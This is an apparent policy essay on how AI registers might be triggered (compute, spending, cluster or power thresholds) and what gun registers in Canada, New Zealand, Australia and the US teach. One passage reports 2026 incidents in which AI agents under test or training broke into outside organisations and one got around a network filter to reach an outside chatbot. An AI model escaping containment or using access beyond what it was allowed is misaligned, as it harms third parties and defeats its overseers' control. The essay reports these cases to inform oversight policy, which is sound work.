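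A better argument for compute, at least for a register, is that developers budget it before a run starts, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler concede that direct tests of a model's capabilities track danger better. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so there is often a record outside the developer as well. The cost of compute also keeps small organisations out of the register. At $2 per chip-hour, the two stages in the example would cost about $143 million.

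Heim and Koessler conclude that officials should use compute as a first filter to choose which models deserve a closer look, and rely on other evidence to decide which safety measures a model needs. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) applies this thinking to registration. It argues that a badly placed threshold will make some companies do paperwork that lawmakers never meant them to do, but that this is a minor burden if it lets the government see who is at the frontier. That seems right for a form like New York's, which requires names and addresses. The argument is less convincing for the long questionnaire that BIS drafted in 2024, and it omits the opposite error, in which a dangerous model never appears on the register.

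Critics of compute thresholds mostly worry about that opposite error. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points out that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and she lists small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) easily outscores Falcon (180 billion). This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a developer can use more compute on a small model by training it on far more text, and both models are well below any legal threshold. But Hooker is right that developers keep getting more out of each operation.

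The Institute for Law & AI cites research finding that improvements in algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26 operations to train about two and a half years earlier. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those that lawmakers originally wanted to know about.

Developers can also use a large model to teach a small one, a technique called distillation. The small model may be nearly as capable as the large one while its own training stays under the threshold. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) both raise this problem. OpenAI's o3-mini suggests how capable a small model can be. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and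 coding within a few months of o1's release, and Epoch AI thinks it probably took less than 10^25 operations to train. If so, o3-mini fell below even the EU's threshold.

Distillation matters much less if the register lists companies. A company that distils its own large model is already on the list because it trained that model. The register would still miss a second company that buys access to the large model, trains a smaller model on its answers, and never does a large training run of its own.

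Compute spent when people use a model is a harder problem. Since o1 appeared in September 2024, developers have built models that give better answers when they use more compute per question. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much compute per question improves a model about as much as five times as much pre-training compute. Four such steps, or 10,000 times the compute per question, would be equivalent to about 600 times the pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, would then perform like one trained with 6 × 10^26.

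The rule is very rough, and Ord adds that many techniques stop helping well before that point. Few users would pay for 10,000 times the compute except on a small number of important tasks. He also explains that a legislator can't just add this compute to the threshold, because the law would then depend on how someone uses a model, which the developer may not know when it files. He tentatively suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 operations for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the emerging view among researchers is that training compute still works as a pre-screen but that governments will need separate rules for the compute used to run models.

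Some dangerous models are small because their subject is narrow. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-design program that normally steers away from poisonous molecules. When researchers reversed that goal, the program listed tens of thousands of possible poisons in less than six hours. Executive Order 14110 tried to deal with this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The institute doubts that officials could check how much of a model's training data was biological. Some narrow models also use so little compute that any threshold low enough to catch them would catch a great deal of harmless research.

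### How many models are above the lines

Nobody outside the companies has an exact count of the models above the EU's compute threshold. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33, and its researchers thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule them out. When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's compute, they estimate it from the model's test scores. They checked this method on models whose compute they knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

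That error is large enough to matter for New York. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes New York's threshold of 10^26. xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, is the only model on the list that is above the threshold with much confidence.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicted about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030 if recent trends continue. Its 2030 figure is 61 if investment levels off and 528 if it booms. These totals leave out models that developers never announce, and they count a model and its fine-tuned versions as one. A register with a separate entry for each version would be longer.

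A legal briefing that Mondaq published in July 2026 still referred to "only a handful" of models above 10^26 and repeated the forecast of about 30 by 2027. The forecast may have been too high, or the count may be out of date. It is hard to know because most of the companies concerned don't publish their training compute.

Whether 235 models would be a problem depends on whether the register lists models or companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025. If ten firms each made 20 models, New York's register of companies would have ten entries, while a register of models would have 200. A company register would grow as falling chip prices let more firms afford a run of 10^26 operations.

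Meanwhile the largest training runs will far exceed the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest model at the time of publication. Starting from Grok-3's estimated total, that would be nearly 5 × 10^29 operations, almost 5,000 times New York's threshold. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically, set each year at some percentile of the models that developers release. In Epoch AI's median forecast, only about 11 notable models in 2030 would have more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, so such a rule could keep the list short. But a company couldn't be sure whether it had to register until it knew what its competitors had trained.

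Heim and Koessler see reasons both to raise and to lower the compute threshold over time, and the right choice probably depends on the register's purpose. If officials want to know who the leading developers are, they should raise the threshold as those developers use more compute. If they want to find every model that could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, they have to lower it as algorithms improve. Lowering it soon produces a very long list. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10^23 operations.

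### Models, companies, clusters and megawatts

Legislators can also set a trigger that doesn't depend on any model. Four possible triggers give different results for the company in the worked example.

| Trigger | Where it comes from | Result for the example | Purpose it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model above 10^25 or 10^26 operations | EU AI Act; New York, with a revenue test added | Notifies the EU; registers in New York if its revenue is above $500 million | Choosing models for closer testing |
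| A company spending over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | Registers only if it spends several times the cost of this run on other AI work | Supervising how a developer runs itself |
| A cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Executive Order 14110 | Nothing: its chips reach 2.5 × 10^19 | Knowing who could carry out a very large run |
| A site above 50 megawatts | The Beyer and Barragán bill | Nothing: its chips need roughly 36 megawatts | Planning for power and locating large sites |

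Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for the company trigger because many of the risks don't come from any single model. A thief might steal an unpublished algorithm, an employee might sabotage the system that monitors other systems, or a company might run hundreds of small models together, each below every threshold. They compare AI developers with banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because financial products change quickly and a failure inside the bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs change little once on sale, so regulators approve each one separately.

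A company trigger also removes the need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. And it avoids giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, which they would have under the most obvious alternative, regulating any model that shows them.

Ball, who joined the White House science office after writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a developer might split its spending among subsidiaries so that none reaches the limit. They reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that the split would be obvious. The second is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, who would be under the limit. They admit that they have no very good answer to this.

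The proposal for a spending threshold gives less detail on how companies would decide which costs count. Its sample definition covers research aimed at models whose reasoning or adaptability is "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company would have to decide which salaries, chips and failed projects to include, and it could argue about this as easily as about compute. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, but a firm whose spending was near it would also have a reason to choose answers that kept it below the threshold. New York's revenue test is easier to check because companies already keep accounts of their sales. But it misses a well-funded developer that spends billions and sells little, which a spending test would catch.

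The company trigger suits a register of names and contacts. New York comes close to that trigger by combining a compute threshold with a revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step.

A cluster threshold measures a company's computing capacity. It can miss a training run of 10^26 operations, as the table shows, because a smaller cluster can reach that total by running for longer. Under the 2023 order the threshold applied to a single data centre, so a company with 60,000 of these chips at each of two sites would have had no cluster to report. Ord expects location to matter less, because developers can spread the compute that answers users' questions over many sites much more easily than the compute for training. Still, officials could use a cluster register to discover a developer they had never heard of, since someone has to buy and house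 the chips before there is any model to report.

Megawatts are a less direct measure of the risk. A 50-megawatt site may store photographs or run a bank's payment system. Chips also become more efficient each year, so a fixed megawatt threshold would correspond to more computation over time. But power is the hardest of these quantities to hide, and the utility usually learns about a large site long before the chips arrive. This makes it a reasonable trigger for rules about electricity, water and emissions. For AI safety, it could at most help officials decide which sites to examine.

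### When the duty starts

The company in the example would pass the EU's threshold on day 12 of its run and New York's on day 116. But the EU's two-week deadline can also start when a developer learns that it will pass the threshold, and a company that has reserved 25,000 chips for three months must know this before the run begins. New York's threshold is harder to foresee. If the company decided on the extra reinforcement learning only after seeing the results of the first stage, it would have had no reason to consider itself a frontier developer until then.

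Officials can learn different things depending on whether the deadline falls before training or before release. Before training, they have no model to test, but they can ask who will have access to the weights and how the developer will protect them. BIS's draft rule would have let them ask up to six months before training began. Before release, the model is finished and has test results, so the three state laws require a public report on each new model at that point. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for months.

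Ord thinks the EU has this gap too. He reads the AI Act as requiring oversight only when a developer deploys its model in the EU. If he is right, a company could keep its best model for its own research and use it to train a better one without telling the EU about either, despite the notification deadline. He concludes that a duty to disclose current capabilities and immediate plans would be very valuable.

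In 2026, AI models caused several security incidents before their release. The break-in at Hugging Face in July happened during an internal OpenAI test. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during evaluations that its staff had set up incorrectly. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got around a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot.

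A duty that began at release would have come too late for the first and last of these. A company register like New York's would have been in time, since both developers qualify through models they trained earlier. The register might also have helped a little with the break-in at Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. If an official had suspected an AI developer during those four days, and had three contacts at each of ten developers, they could have phoned them all in an afternoon and asked them to check their test logs.

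Probably none of the four triggers would have prevented the incidents. The agents got out because of how the companies had isolated their tests, which officials can't judge from a compute total. A company can also run a risky test months after training ends, when it would no longer cross a threshold. A more relevant duty would start when a developer first gives an unreleased model tools and a route to the internet. The SAFE AI Act's outline comes fairly close, because government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. Even this would have missed the September incident, in which the agent was still in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned in 2025 that dangerous behaviour, if it appeared, would probably do so during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to judge. Only a notice filed before the training run could have preceded that incident, and BIS's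 draft questions would have let officials ask at that point how the company planned to contain its agents.

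## Registering every gun: Canada, New Zealand and Australia

No AI register has run long enough for anyone to measure what it costs or prevents, but several gun registers have. Canada began registering every rifle and shotgun in 1998 and stopped in 2012. During that time, auditors examined the programme twice and the national police evaluated it. New Zealand gave up its register of rifles and shotguns in 1983 and opened a new one forty years later. Australia is now joining its state and territory registers into one.

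### Two duties that people called "the registry"

Canada has required owners to register handguns since 1934, but for most of the 20th century it had no list of long guns, and hunters and farmers own millions of them. In 1989 a man murdered 14 women at an engineering school in Montreal with a semi-automatic rifle he had bought legally. Campaigners pressed for tighter controls, and Parliament passed the Firearms Act in 1995.

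The Act required every gun owner to get a licence by 1 January 2001, and officials would refuse one to anyone they considered dangerous. Owners also had to register each of their guns by 1 January 2003, so that the record linked each gun to a licensed person. In 2001 the government estimated that Canada had 2.46 million owners and 7.9 million guns.

According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006), the programme was meant to reduce gun violence by controlling who acquires and keeps guns, regulating certain types, preventing misuse and helping police investigate crimes. These aims are broad, and officials could pursue some of them by licensing owners without registering guns. Keeping guns away from violent people, for example, mostly depends on screening owners. But Canadians came to call the whole programme "the gun registry", and most of the cost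 figures in the later political argument combine licensing and registration.

Several provinces thought from the start that licensing every owner and registering every gun was an unproven way to reduce violent crime. Alberta went to court, arguing that the federal government had no power to impose these rules, and five other provinces supported the challenge. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 2000. Five provinces still refused to run the programme, so the federal government had to set up its own offices there.

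### From $2 million to $946 million

In 1994 the Department of Justice estimated that the programme would cost 119 million Canadian dollars over five years and bring in $117 million in fees, leaving taxpayers to pay about $2 million. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Department of Justice — Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002) traces what happened to this estimate.

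| Date | Estimated or reported cost | Period |
|---|---|---|
| November 1994 | $119 million, or $2 million after fees | Five years |
| May 1998 | $544 million | 1995 to 2003 |
| February 2000 | $764 million | 1995 to 2003 |
| May 2000 | Over $1 billion | 1995 to 2005 |
| Actual, March 2005 | $1,045 million, or $946 million after fees | 1995 to 2005 |

The 1994 estimate was too low even for the programme as planned. The department had expected to spend $4.60 to process a gun registration and $5.50 to process a licence. By 1996 it had revised these figures to $16.28 for an owner's first gun and $23.75 for a licence. Even at those higher rates, processing all 7.9 million guns and 2.46 million licences would have cost about $187 million, which doesn't account for the total.

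The department began building its computer system before the government had settled the rules. The regulations came into force in December 1998, three years after the Act. Each change to a form or procedure meant changing the software, and by 1999 the department had issued more than 1,000 change orders. Changing how clerks entered data from a form could take three to six months and cost millions of dollars.

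Part of this complexity came from the register's two purposes. The department had designed the system to process applications and also to collect detailed descriptions of guns for criminal investigations. It later told the government that investigators needed much more information than the programme needed to run. Owners had trouble answering the questions, and about 90% of applications contained errors or omissions, though the department had predicted 20% for licences and 40% for registrations. Staff had planned to handle most applications on paper but had to contact a great many owners instead.

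The system cost almost $190 million, including its operation, against an original estimate of $85 million. In 2001 the department decided to replace it, again before Parliament had finished changing the law. The contractor completed the replacement to the old requirements in March 2003. The firearms agency then put the work on hold because the requirements were about to change, and the delay cost $30.6 million over two years. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada put the eventual cost of the second system at about $90 million, nearly three times the original estimate.

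Fees brought in much less than planned, partly because the government cut, waived and refunded them to persuade people to apply. In 1994 the government also earmarked $126 million for prisons and parole, because the Act lengthened sentences for gun crimes, but it did not mention this to Parliament when it presented the $119 million estimate the next year. It later moved most of the $126 million to the Department of Justice for the gun programme.

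Even the totals are somewhat uncertain. The auditors stopped their 2002 audit because the department's figures were too unreliable, and they thought the $688 million it reported spending by then understated the cost to the government. In 2006 they found the accounts much better, apart from two errors in recording the new computer system.

Canada's trouble with volume is a poor argument against New York's statement, because a register of ten companies will never have a backlog of forms. It is a better warning about a register of AI chips, which would have to record millions of objects that owners resell. Changing rules could cause trouble for a register of any size. BIS's 2024 draft left its list of questions open, so a company building software to answer them could not have known what the next questionnaire would include.

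### How much of it was true

The government responded to the errors by relaxing its requirements so that it could meet the deadline. It let owners describe their guns with "reasonable accuracy", stopped requiring details such as the model and exact barrel length, and postponed checks until a gun changed hands. By October 2004, volunteers had verified only 27% of the guns in the register.

After that date owners transferred almost 142,000 guns that nobody had checked before. Verifiers corrected the make on 12% of the certificates, the type of action (such as bolt-action or semi-automatic) on 9%, and the serial number on 3%. Only 0.1% of the guns were in the wrong legal category, so the register was very accurate for deciding what kind of licence an owner needed. It was less reliable for tracing, because an officer who searches for the correct serial number may not find a gun that the owner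 entered under a wrong one. If 3% of the 7.4 million guns in the 2009 register had a wrong number, that would be about 220,000 guns.

These rates come from guns that owners sold or gave away, and the records for other guns may be better or worse. The agency did not know how many of its records were incomplete. When it wrote to owners to cancel registrations, 23% of the letters came back undeliverable.

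Nobody knows how many guns stayed out of the register, because nobody knows how many guns Canadians owned. The minister told Parliament in early 2003 that owners had registered more than 6 million, according to openparliament.ca, a website that republishes parliamentary debates. That is about three quarters of the department's 2001 estimate of 7.9 million guns, but its estimate the year before was 5.9 million, which would mean that everybody had complied. From 2006 a new government that wanted to abolish the long-gun register protected some owners of unregistered long guns from prosecution, and many people took this to mean that they no longer had to register.

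The agency also had difficulty acting on what it knew. Between July and October 2005 it cancelled the registrations of 2,653 guns because the owners' licences had expired. Owners were supposed to renew their licences or get rid of their guns, but the agency didn't know what had happened to 62% of the guns. It had no power to collect guns, and until October 2008 police forces did not have to report the ones they seized.

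### What police can do with a register

Licensing did most of what the public imagined the register did. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which took over the programme in 2006, ran a daily computer check of every licence holder against police incident reports, and officials revoked 1,800 licences in 2008. Neither task required a list of guns. Officials could use the register to answer a few questions that licensing leaves open.

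| What an officer wants to know | From licences alone | With a register as well |
|---|---|---|
| May this person have guns? | Yes | Adds little |
| Which guns should be in this house? | No | Those the owner has registered |
| Whose is this rifle, found at a crime scene? | No | The last owner on record |
| Did the seller pass it to a licensed buyer? | Only if she or the buyer admits the sale | The register shows any approved transfer |
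| Has a man under a court ban handed in all his guns? | No | Officers can compare his guns with the list |

The last row may be the most useful. If a court bans a violent husband from owning guns and he hands over two rifles, officers who know only that he has a licence can't tell whether there is a third. The Supreme Court relied on examples like this in 2000, when it found licensing and registration closely linked. It noted that without a register, officials could not establish whether the buyer of a gun had a licence. But the register helps only with guns that someone has registered. If officers treat an empty record as proof that a house has no guns, they may be in more danger than if they had no register.

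The RCMP's *Canadian Firearms Program Evaluation* (2010) reported that police queries to the firearms database rose from an average of 1,811 a day in 2003 to 9,806 in 2009. Supporters took the 2009 figure as proof that officers relied on the register, although some of the growth came from software. Several forces, including Toronto's, had set their systems to query the database automatically whenever an officer looked somebody up in the national police computer.

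The type of query matters more than the total. In 2009 about 69% of the daily queries were by a person's name and 27% by address. Only 271 a day, or 3%, were by serial number, which is how an officer would normally trace a gun. A name search could show a person's licence and a list of their guns, so some of those officers learned something that licence records alone would not have shown, but the query count doesn't show how many did, or how often the answer changed what an officer did.

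The evaluators also surveyed trained users, 81% of whom agreed that the system's results had been useful in major operations. This is fairly weak evidence, because people who had taken the training were probably more inclined to like the system, and the RCMP was evaluating its own programme. The rise in sworn statements that the programme prepared for prosecutors, from 1,150 in 2003 to 3,606 in 2007, is more concrete evidence, though the statements covered licences as well as guns.

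The evaluation also reported that when police forces began recording the guns in their custody in late 2008, 46.5% of the long guns they had seized were in the register. Supporters can argue that this gave officers a named owner to start from in nearly half of all cases, and opponents that the register missed more than half of the guns after ten years and about a billion dollars. An MP quoted on openparliament.ca argued that very few guns used in crime had ever been registered. The 46.5% figure can't confirm or refute this, because police seize guns for many reasons, including unsafe storage and court bans on owners who had registered everything.

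### What the register itself cost

The evaluation is one of the few sources that separate the two duties. In 2008–09 the programme planned to spend $86.5 million, of which $22.3 million was for registration. Most of the rest was for licensing and payments to provinces. The $22.3 million also covered handguns, which every party wanted to keep on the register.

So registration took about a quarter of the budget. If it had taken the same share from the beginning, it would account for roughly $240 million of the $946 million spent by 2005. This is a guess, because the expensive computer system served both duties and nobody published a split for the early years. The share could easily have been higher then, while millions of guns were going through the system for the first time.

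Officials gave very different figures for the cost of Canada's long-gun registry. *Savings would fall between $1.6 million and $4-million*, in Maclean's, reports that a spokesman for Vic Toews, the public safety minister, told the media in 2010 that the registry had cost $2 billion. That figure was too high even for the whole firearms programme, including licensing, prisons and parole, which RCMP tables show had a gross cost of about $1.4 billion by March 2009. An RCMP deputy commissioner agreed at a parliamentary committee that long guns accounted for less than $20 million a year, according to openparliament.ca.

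The magazine's headline figure comes from Peter Hall, a consultant the RCMP commissioned in 2009. He estimated that ending long-gun registration would save at most $4,025,000 a year, from 63 full-time jobs and some computing costs. This is compatible with the $22.3 million, which is the share of running costs that accountants assigned to all registration. Hall's estimate covers only what the government would stop paying if it dropped long guns but kept the offices, computers and call centre it needed anyway for handguns and licences.

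*RCMP report*, from Maclean's, put the cost of the whole firearms programme at $1.1 million to $3.6 million a year. The programme had a budget of $86.5 million, so that can't be right, and the figure probably covers only long-gun registration.

Hall's estimate weakens the financial case for abolition, since most of the money had already been spent and closing the register wouldn't recover it. But it doesn't show that Canada was right to build the register. A legislator deciding in 1995 had to weigh the full cost of setting it up, including the risk of a failed computer project. By 2012, the only question was whether the register was worth a few million dollars a year. Supporters and opponents were often answering different questions, with supporters considering the annual cost and opponents the setup cost.

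### Abolition and Quebec's claim to the data

Toews opened the main debate on abolition in October 2011 by calling the register a "nearly 17-year-old legacy of waste" (openparliament.ca, 2011). The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Criminal Code and the Firearms Act* received royal assent on 5 April 2012. Owners no longer had to register ordinary rifles and shotguns, but they still needed a licence and had to register handguns and other restricted weapons.

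The Act also ordered officials to destroy the long-gun records. By October 2012 the RCMP had deleted them for every province except Quebec. Quebec wanted to start its own register and had asked for its residents' data as soon as the government introduced the bill. The federal government refused, and Quebec went to court to get the data and stop the deletion.

In March 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against Quebec by five votes to four (Dupuis, Forget and Thibodeau, 2018, *Legislative Summary of Bill C-52*). The majority held that Parliament could order the destruction of the records under its criminal law power, which it had also used to create them. Quebec had no legal right to the data, although its officials had helped to collect it. The four dissenting judges considered the register a joint federal-provincial project, and would have made Ottawa hand over the Quebec records before deleting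 its own. The RCMP deleted the Quebec records the following month.

One copy of the database survived because of a separate dispute over a freedom-of-information request, filed in March 2012 before abolition took effect. The Information Commissioner, who oversees such requests, found that the RCMP had destroyed records it knew the access law covered, and she referred the matter to the attorney general as possible obstruction. In June 2015 Parliament retroactively exempted the destruction from the access law. After a change of government, Parliament reversed the exemption in a later Act. Quebec had already passed its own registration law in 2016, and gun owners there had to register their long guns again.

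The Coalition for Gun Control's *ATI Documents Show Eliminating Gun Registry Will Save Only $2 Million* (2013) gives the register's supporters' account of what abolition achieved. RCMP documents the coalition obtained put the savings at $2 million a year. They also listed new expenses that would use up the money, such as closer screening of licence applicants and help for police forces with tracing, because Canada would no longer have records of who owned ordinary long guns. Opponents thought the register should go even if it cost little to keep, because they saw it as a burden on hunters and farmers who had done nothing wrong and a distraction from gangs and smuggling.

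### Whether it saved lives

The auditors did not examine whether the programme reduced gun violence, and the agency running it could not show that it did. The RCMP evaluation found that gun deaths fell by about 12% between 2001 and 2004 but acknowledged that other changes might have contributed. Gun deaths in Canada had already been falling well before 1995. To measure the law's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, and they have reached opposite conclusions about its effect on homicide.

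In a 2011 paper in the *Canadian Journal of Criminology and Criminal Justice*, Étienne Blais, Marie-Pier Gagné and Isabelle Linteau tracked homicides in each province from 1974 to 2004, controlling for social and economic changes. They repeated the analysis with many combinations of control variables to check whether the result depended on a particular choice. The 1995 law was associated with a fall of roughly 5 to 10% in gun homicides, depending on the province, and they found no sign that killers had switched to other weapons.

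Caillin Langmann, an emergency doctor, studied Canada's national figures from 1974 to 2008 in the *Journal of Interpersonal Violence* (2012) and found no evidence that the country's gun laws had reduced gun homicides or killings of spouses. He used three methods. The first compared the trend before and after each law. The second predicted later homicides from the earlier pattern and checked whether the actual figures differed. The third looked for points where the trend changed, without using the dates of the laws. He also tested separately for the start of licensing in 2001 and of long-gun registration in 2003, and again found no evidence of a reduction.

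In a second study, published in *PLOS ONE* in 2020, Langmann extended the period to 2016 and added suicide. He again found no consistent link between the laws and homicide. Among men aged 45 and over, fewer suicides involved guns, but more involved hanging, and the total stayed about the same.

The models differ in three ways that could explain the disagreement. First, Blais and his colleagues had many more data points, because they used a series for each province where Langmann had one for the whole country. This makes small effects easier to detect, but the federal law applied to every province at the same time, so there was no province without it to compare against. Second, they treated the 1995 law as a single change, while Langmann also tested its parts at the dates when owners had to comply. Third, the studies controlled for different social trends, which matters a lot because homicide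 was already falling for other reasons.

Langmann's result is not strong evidence that the law had no effect. Canada had roughly 150 to 220 gun homicides a year in the 2000s, so a 5 to 10% fall would mean about 8 to 20 fewer deaths a year, and the total often changes by more than that from one year to the next. A study of yearly national totals would probably miss an effect of that size.

Even if Blais and his colleagues are right, they did not show that the register caused the fall. The 1995 law also introduced licences for all owners, longer sentences and a ban on many small handguns. The deadline for registering long guns was January 2003, and the study's data ended in 2004. Most of any effect they measured therefore came before registration was complete, and is at least as likely to have come from licensing. Their finding is better evidence for the law as a whole than for the register,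 although supporters often cited it to show that the register worked.

American research has a similar problem separating registration from licensing. Daniel Webster, Jon Vernick and Lisa Hepburn, in *Injury Prevention* (2001), used federal traces of guns police recovered in 25 US cities in 1997 and 1998. In a trace, officials ask the manufacturer, then the distributor, then the shop, to find the first retail buyer. The researchers calculated the share of each city's crime guns first sold by a dealer in the same state.

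The average was 33.7% in cities where state law required both licensing and registration, 72.7% where it required only one, and 84.2% where it required neither. This suggests that criminals find it harder to get guns from local shops in states with both rules, perhaps because police are likely to question a registered buyer who passes a gun on. The difference is large, and the researchers adjusted for several other explanations.

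But the study compares cities at one time and doesn't follow any state before and after a change in its law. States with both rules also tend to have other strict gun laws. Two thirds of the guns in the strictest cities still came from elsewhere, mostly from states with weaker laws. The study doesn't show whether fewer people died. It supports a claim only about the diversion of guns to criminals, and only for the two rules combined.

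RAND, an American research organisation, reviews studies of gun policy and includes only those with designs strong enough to suggest cause and effect. It rates the evidence on American registration and sales-recording laws as inconclusive at best, and for most outcomes it has found no study that qualifies. This does not mean that registration has no effect. Few US states have registered all guns, and few have changed their rules in a period with good data, so researchers have had little to compare.

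### New Zealand and Australia

For most of the twentieth century, New Zealand police registered rifles on paper records in local offices. Owners moved, sold guns or died without anyone updating the files, and when police checked samples of entries, they found many were wrong. The Arms Act of 1983 replaced the long-gun register with a licence for each owner, though police kept registering pistols and other restricted weapons. In 1997 a retired judge, Thomas Thorp, reviewed the law and recommended registering all guns again, but the government did not do so.

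In March 2019 a man murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. He had legally bought semi-automatic rifles with a standard licence, and the police had no record of how many guns he owned. Parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons within weeks and voted for a new register in 2020.

The new register opened in June 2023, and owners have until the end of August 2028 to enter all their guns. They must do so sooner if they buy or sell a gun or apply for a new licence. This spreads out the work that Canada tried to finish by a single deadline, and the first entries come from owners who are already dealing with officials. The government set aside roughly NZ$200 million in 2022 for the new firearms authority as a whole, so that figure again combines the costs of registration and licensing.

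It is too early to judge compliance. Owners who have not registered may be waiting for the deadline, and police have only rough estimates of the total, between about 1.2 and 1.5 million guns. A new government took office in late 2023, reviewed the register and decided in 2025 to keep it, although ACT, a coalition party, formally disagreed. Opponents argue, much as in Canada, that gangs will not register their guns. Supporters reply that gangs get many of their guns from licensed buyers, who until 2023 could resell a rifle without leaving a record.

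Australia had already accepted registration for all guns in 1996, after a man killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. But each state and territory kept its own register, some still partly on paper, so an officer in Queensland could not easily see which guns a suspect had registered in New South Wales. In December 2022 three people on a rural property in Wieambilla, Queensland, shot dead two police officers and a neighbour. Police associations campaigned for a shared system, and a year later the federal and state governments agreed to build a National Firearms Register.

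The Australian federal government allocated A$161.3 million over four years, mainly to clean up and connect existing gun records, and plans to finish in mid-2028. The task differs from Canada's because most Australian owners registered their guns long ago. But it is still a large computing project, and computing was the part of the Canadian programme that went worst.

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen, a father and son, killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The father had a licence and six registered guns. The state's register was therefore accurate and available to the police, but it did not prevent the attack because nothing in the record required anyone to act. Australia's governments agreed the next day to speed up the national register and to limit how many guns one person may own. New South Wales soon limited most owners to four guns, and farmers and some others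 to ten. Police can enforce that limit only if they know how many guns each owner has.

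## Registering a small class of dangerous items: machine guns, pathogens and chemical plants

The US government has run several registers that, unlike the New South Wales register, require someone to act. Each covers a limited class of dangerous things, and an official must approve the sale of a machine gun, a laboratory's work with anthrax or a chemical plant's security plan. These programmes are partly licensing schemes, so whatever they achieved may have come from the approvals rather than the lists.

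### A register built to collect a tax

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934, after gangs had fought each other with submachine guns and sawn-off shotguns during Prohibition. The Act covers machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and "any other weapon", a category that includes guns that look like pens or canes. Since 1968 it has also covered grenades and other "destructive devices". It leaves out ordinary rifles and handguns. An early draft included handguns, but Congress dropped them after gun owners objected.

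Lawmakers doubted that Congress could ban guns outright, so they taxed them. Anyone who made or transferred one of these weapons owed $200, worth about $5,000 today. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas said in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF* (2026) that Congress meant the tax to drive the weapons off the market. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1937 and accepted the registration rules because they helped officials collect it. The register's legal purpose was therefore to raise revenue, although Congress mainly wanted fewer weapons in gangsters' hands.

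To sell a silencer under these rules, the owner applies to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The buyer supplies fingerprints, a photograph and a home address, and sends a copy of the form to the local police chief, who can tell ATF of any reason to refuse. The buyer may not collect the silencer until ATF approves, which can take weeks. ATF's approval also registers the silencer's serial number to the new owner. Anyone who has an unregistered weapon of this kind risks up to ten years in prison.

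ATF treats the register's entries as confidential tax information, so it generally can't let a local police force look through them. The register is therefore narrow in its permitted uses as well as its scope.

The National Firearms Act's register has grown without any change in the definition of the weapons it covers, because the $200 tax has lost about 96% of its value. Congress never adjusted it for inflation. The register now holds about 6.9 million silencers, 1.2 million short-barrelled rifles and 210,000 short-barrelled shotguns, according to The Trace's *Major Parts of the 1934 National Firearms Act Have Been Suspended*.

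### Haynes and the limit on using the filings

Until 1968 the Act also required people who already had an unregistered weapon to register it. Almost all of them had broken the law, by making the weapon without paying the tax or by getting it from someone who hadn't paid, so filling in the form truthfully was close to confessing.

Prosecutors charged Miles Haynes with possessing an unregistered firearm. He argued that the duty to register violated the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, and pleaded guilty after the trial judge rejected the argument. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction by seven votes to one. The ruling made the privilege a complete defence, so in practice the government could punish only the rare owner whose registration form would not have revealed a crime.

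The Court could have kept the duty and barred prosecutors from using the forms. It declined to write such a limit itself, which left the problem to Congress. Later that year Congress rewrote the Act in three ways:

- Only makers, importers and sellers now register weapons. Someone who holds an illegal one cannot register it even if she wants to.
- People who already had unregistered weapons got 30 days to enter them, and the U.S. Code records a promise that officials would not use those forms as evidence against them.
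- Section 5848, the U.S. Code's *Restrictive use of information*, made a similar promise permanent.

Under section 5848, prosecutors may not use a person's filing as evidence against them for a crime committed before or at the same time as the filing. If a man's application to buy a silencer shows that he was living in a state where he had no right to keep another of his guns, prosecutors can't use the form to prove that offence. They can still charge him with lying on the form, and they can use it as evidence if he shoots someone a year later.

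The Supreme Court upheld the new system in *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about unregistered hand grenades. The government told the justices that in practice it did not give the filings to other law enforcement authorities, except to confirm that someone had not registered.

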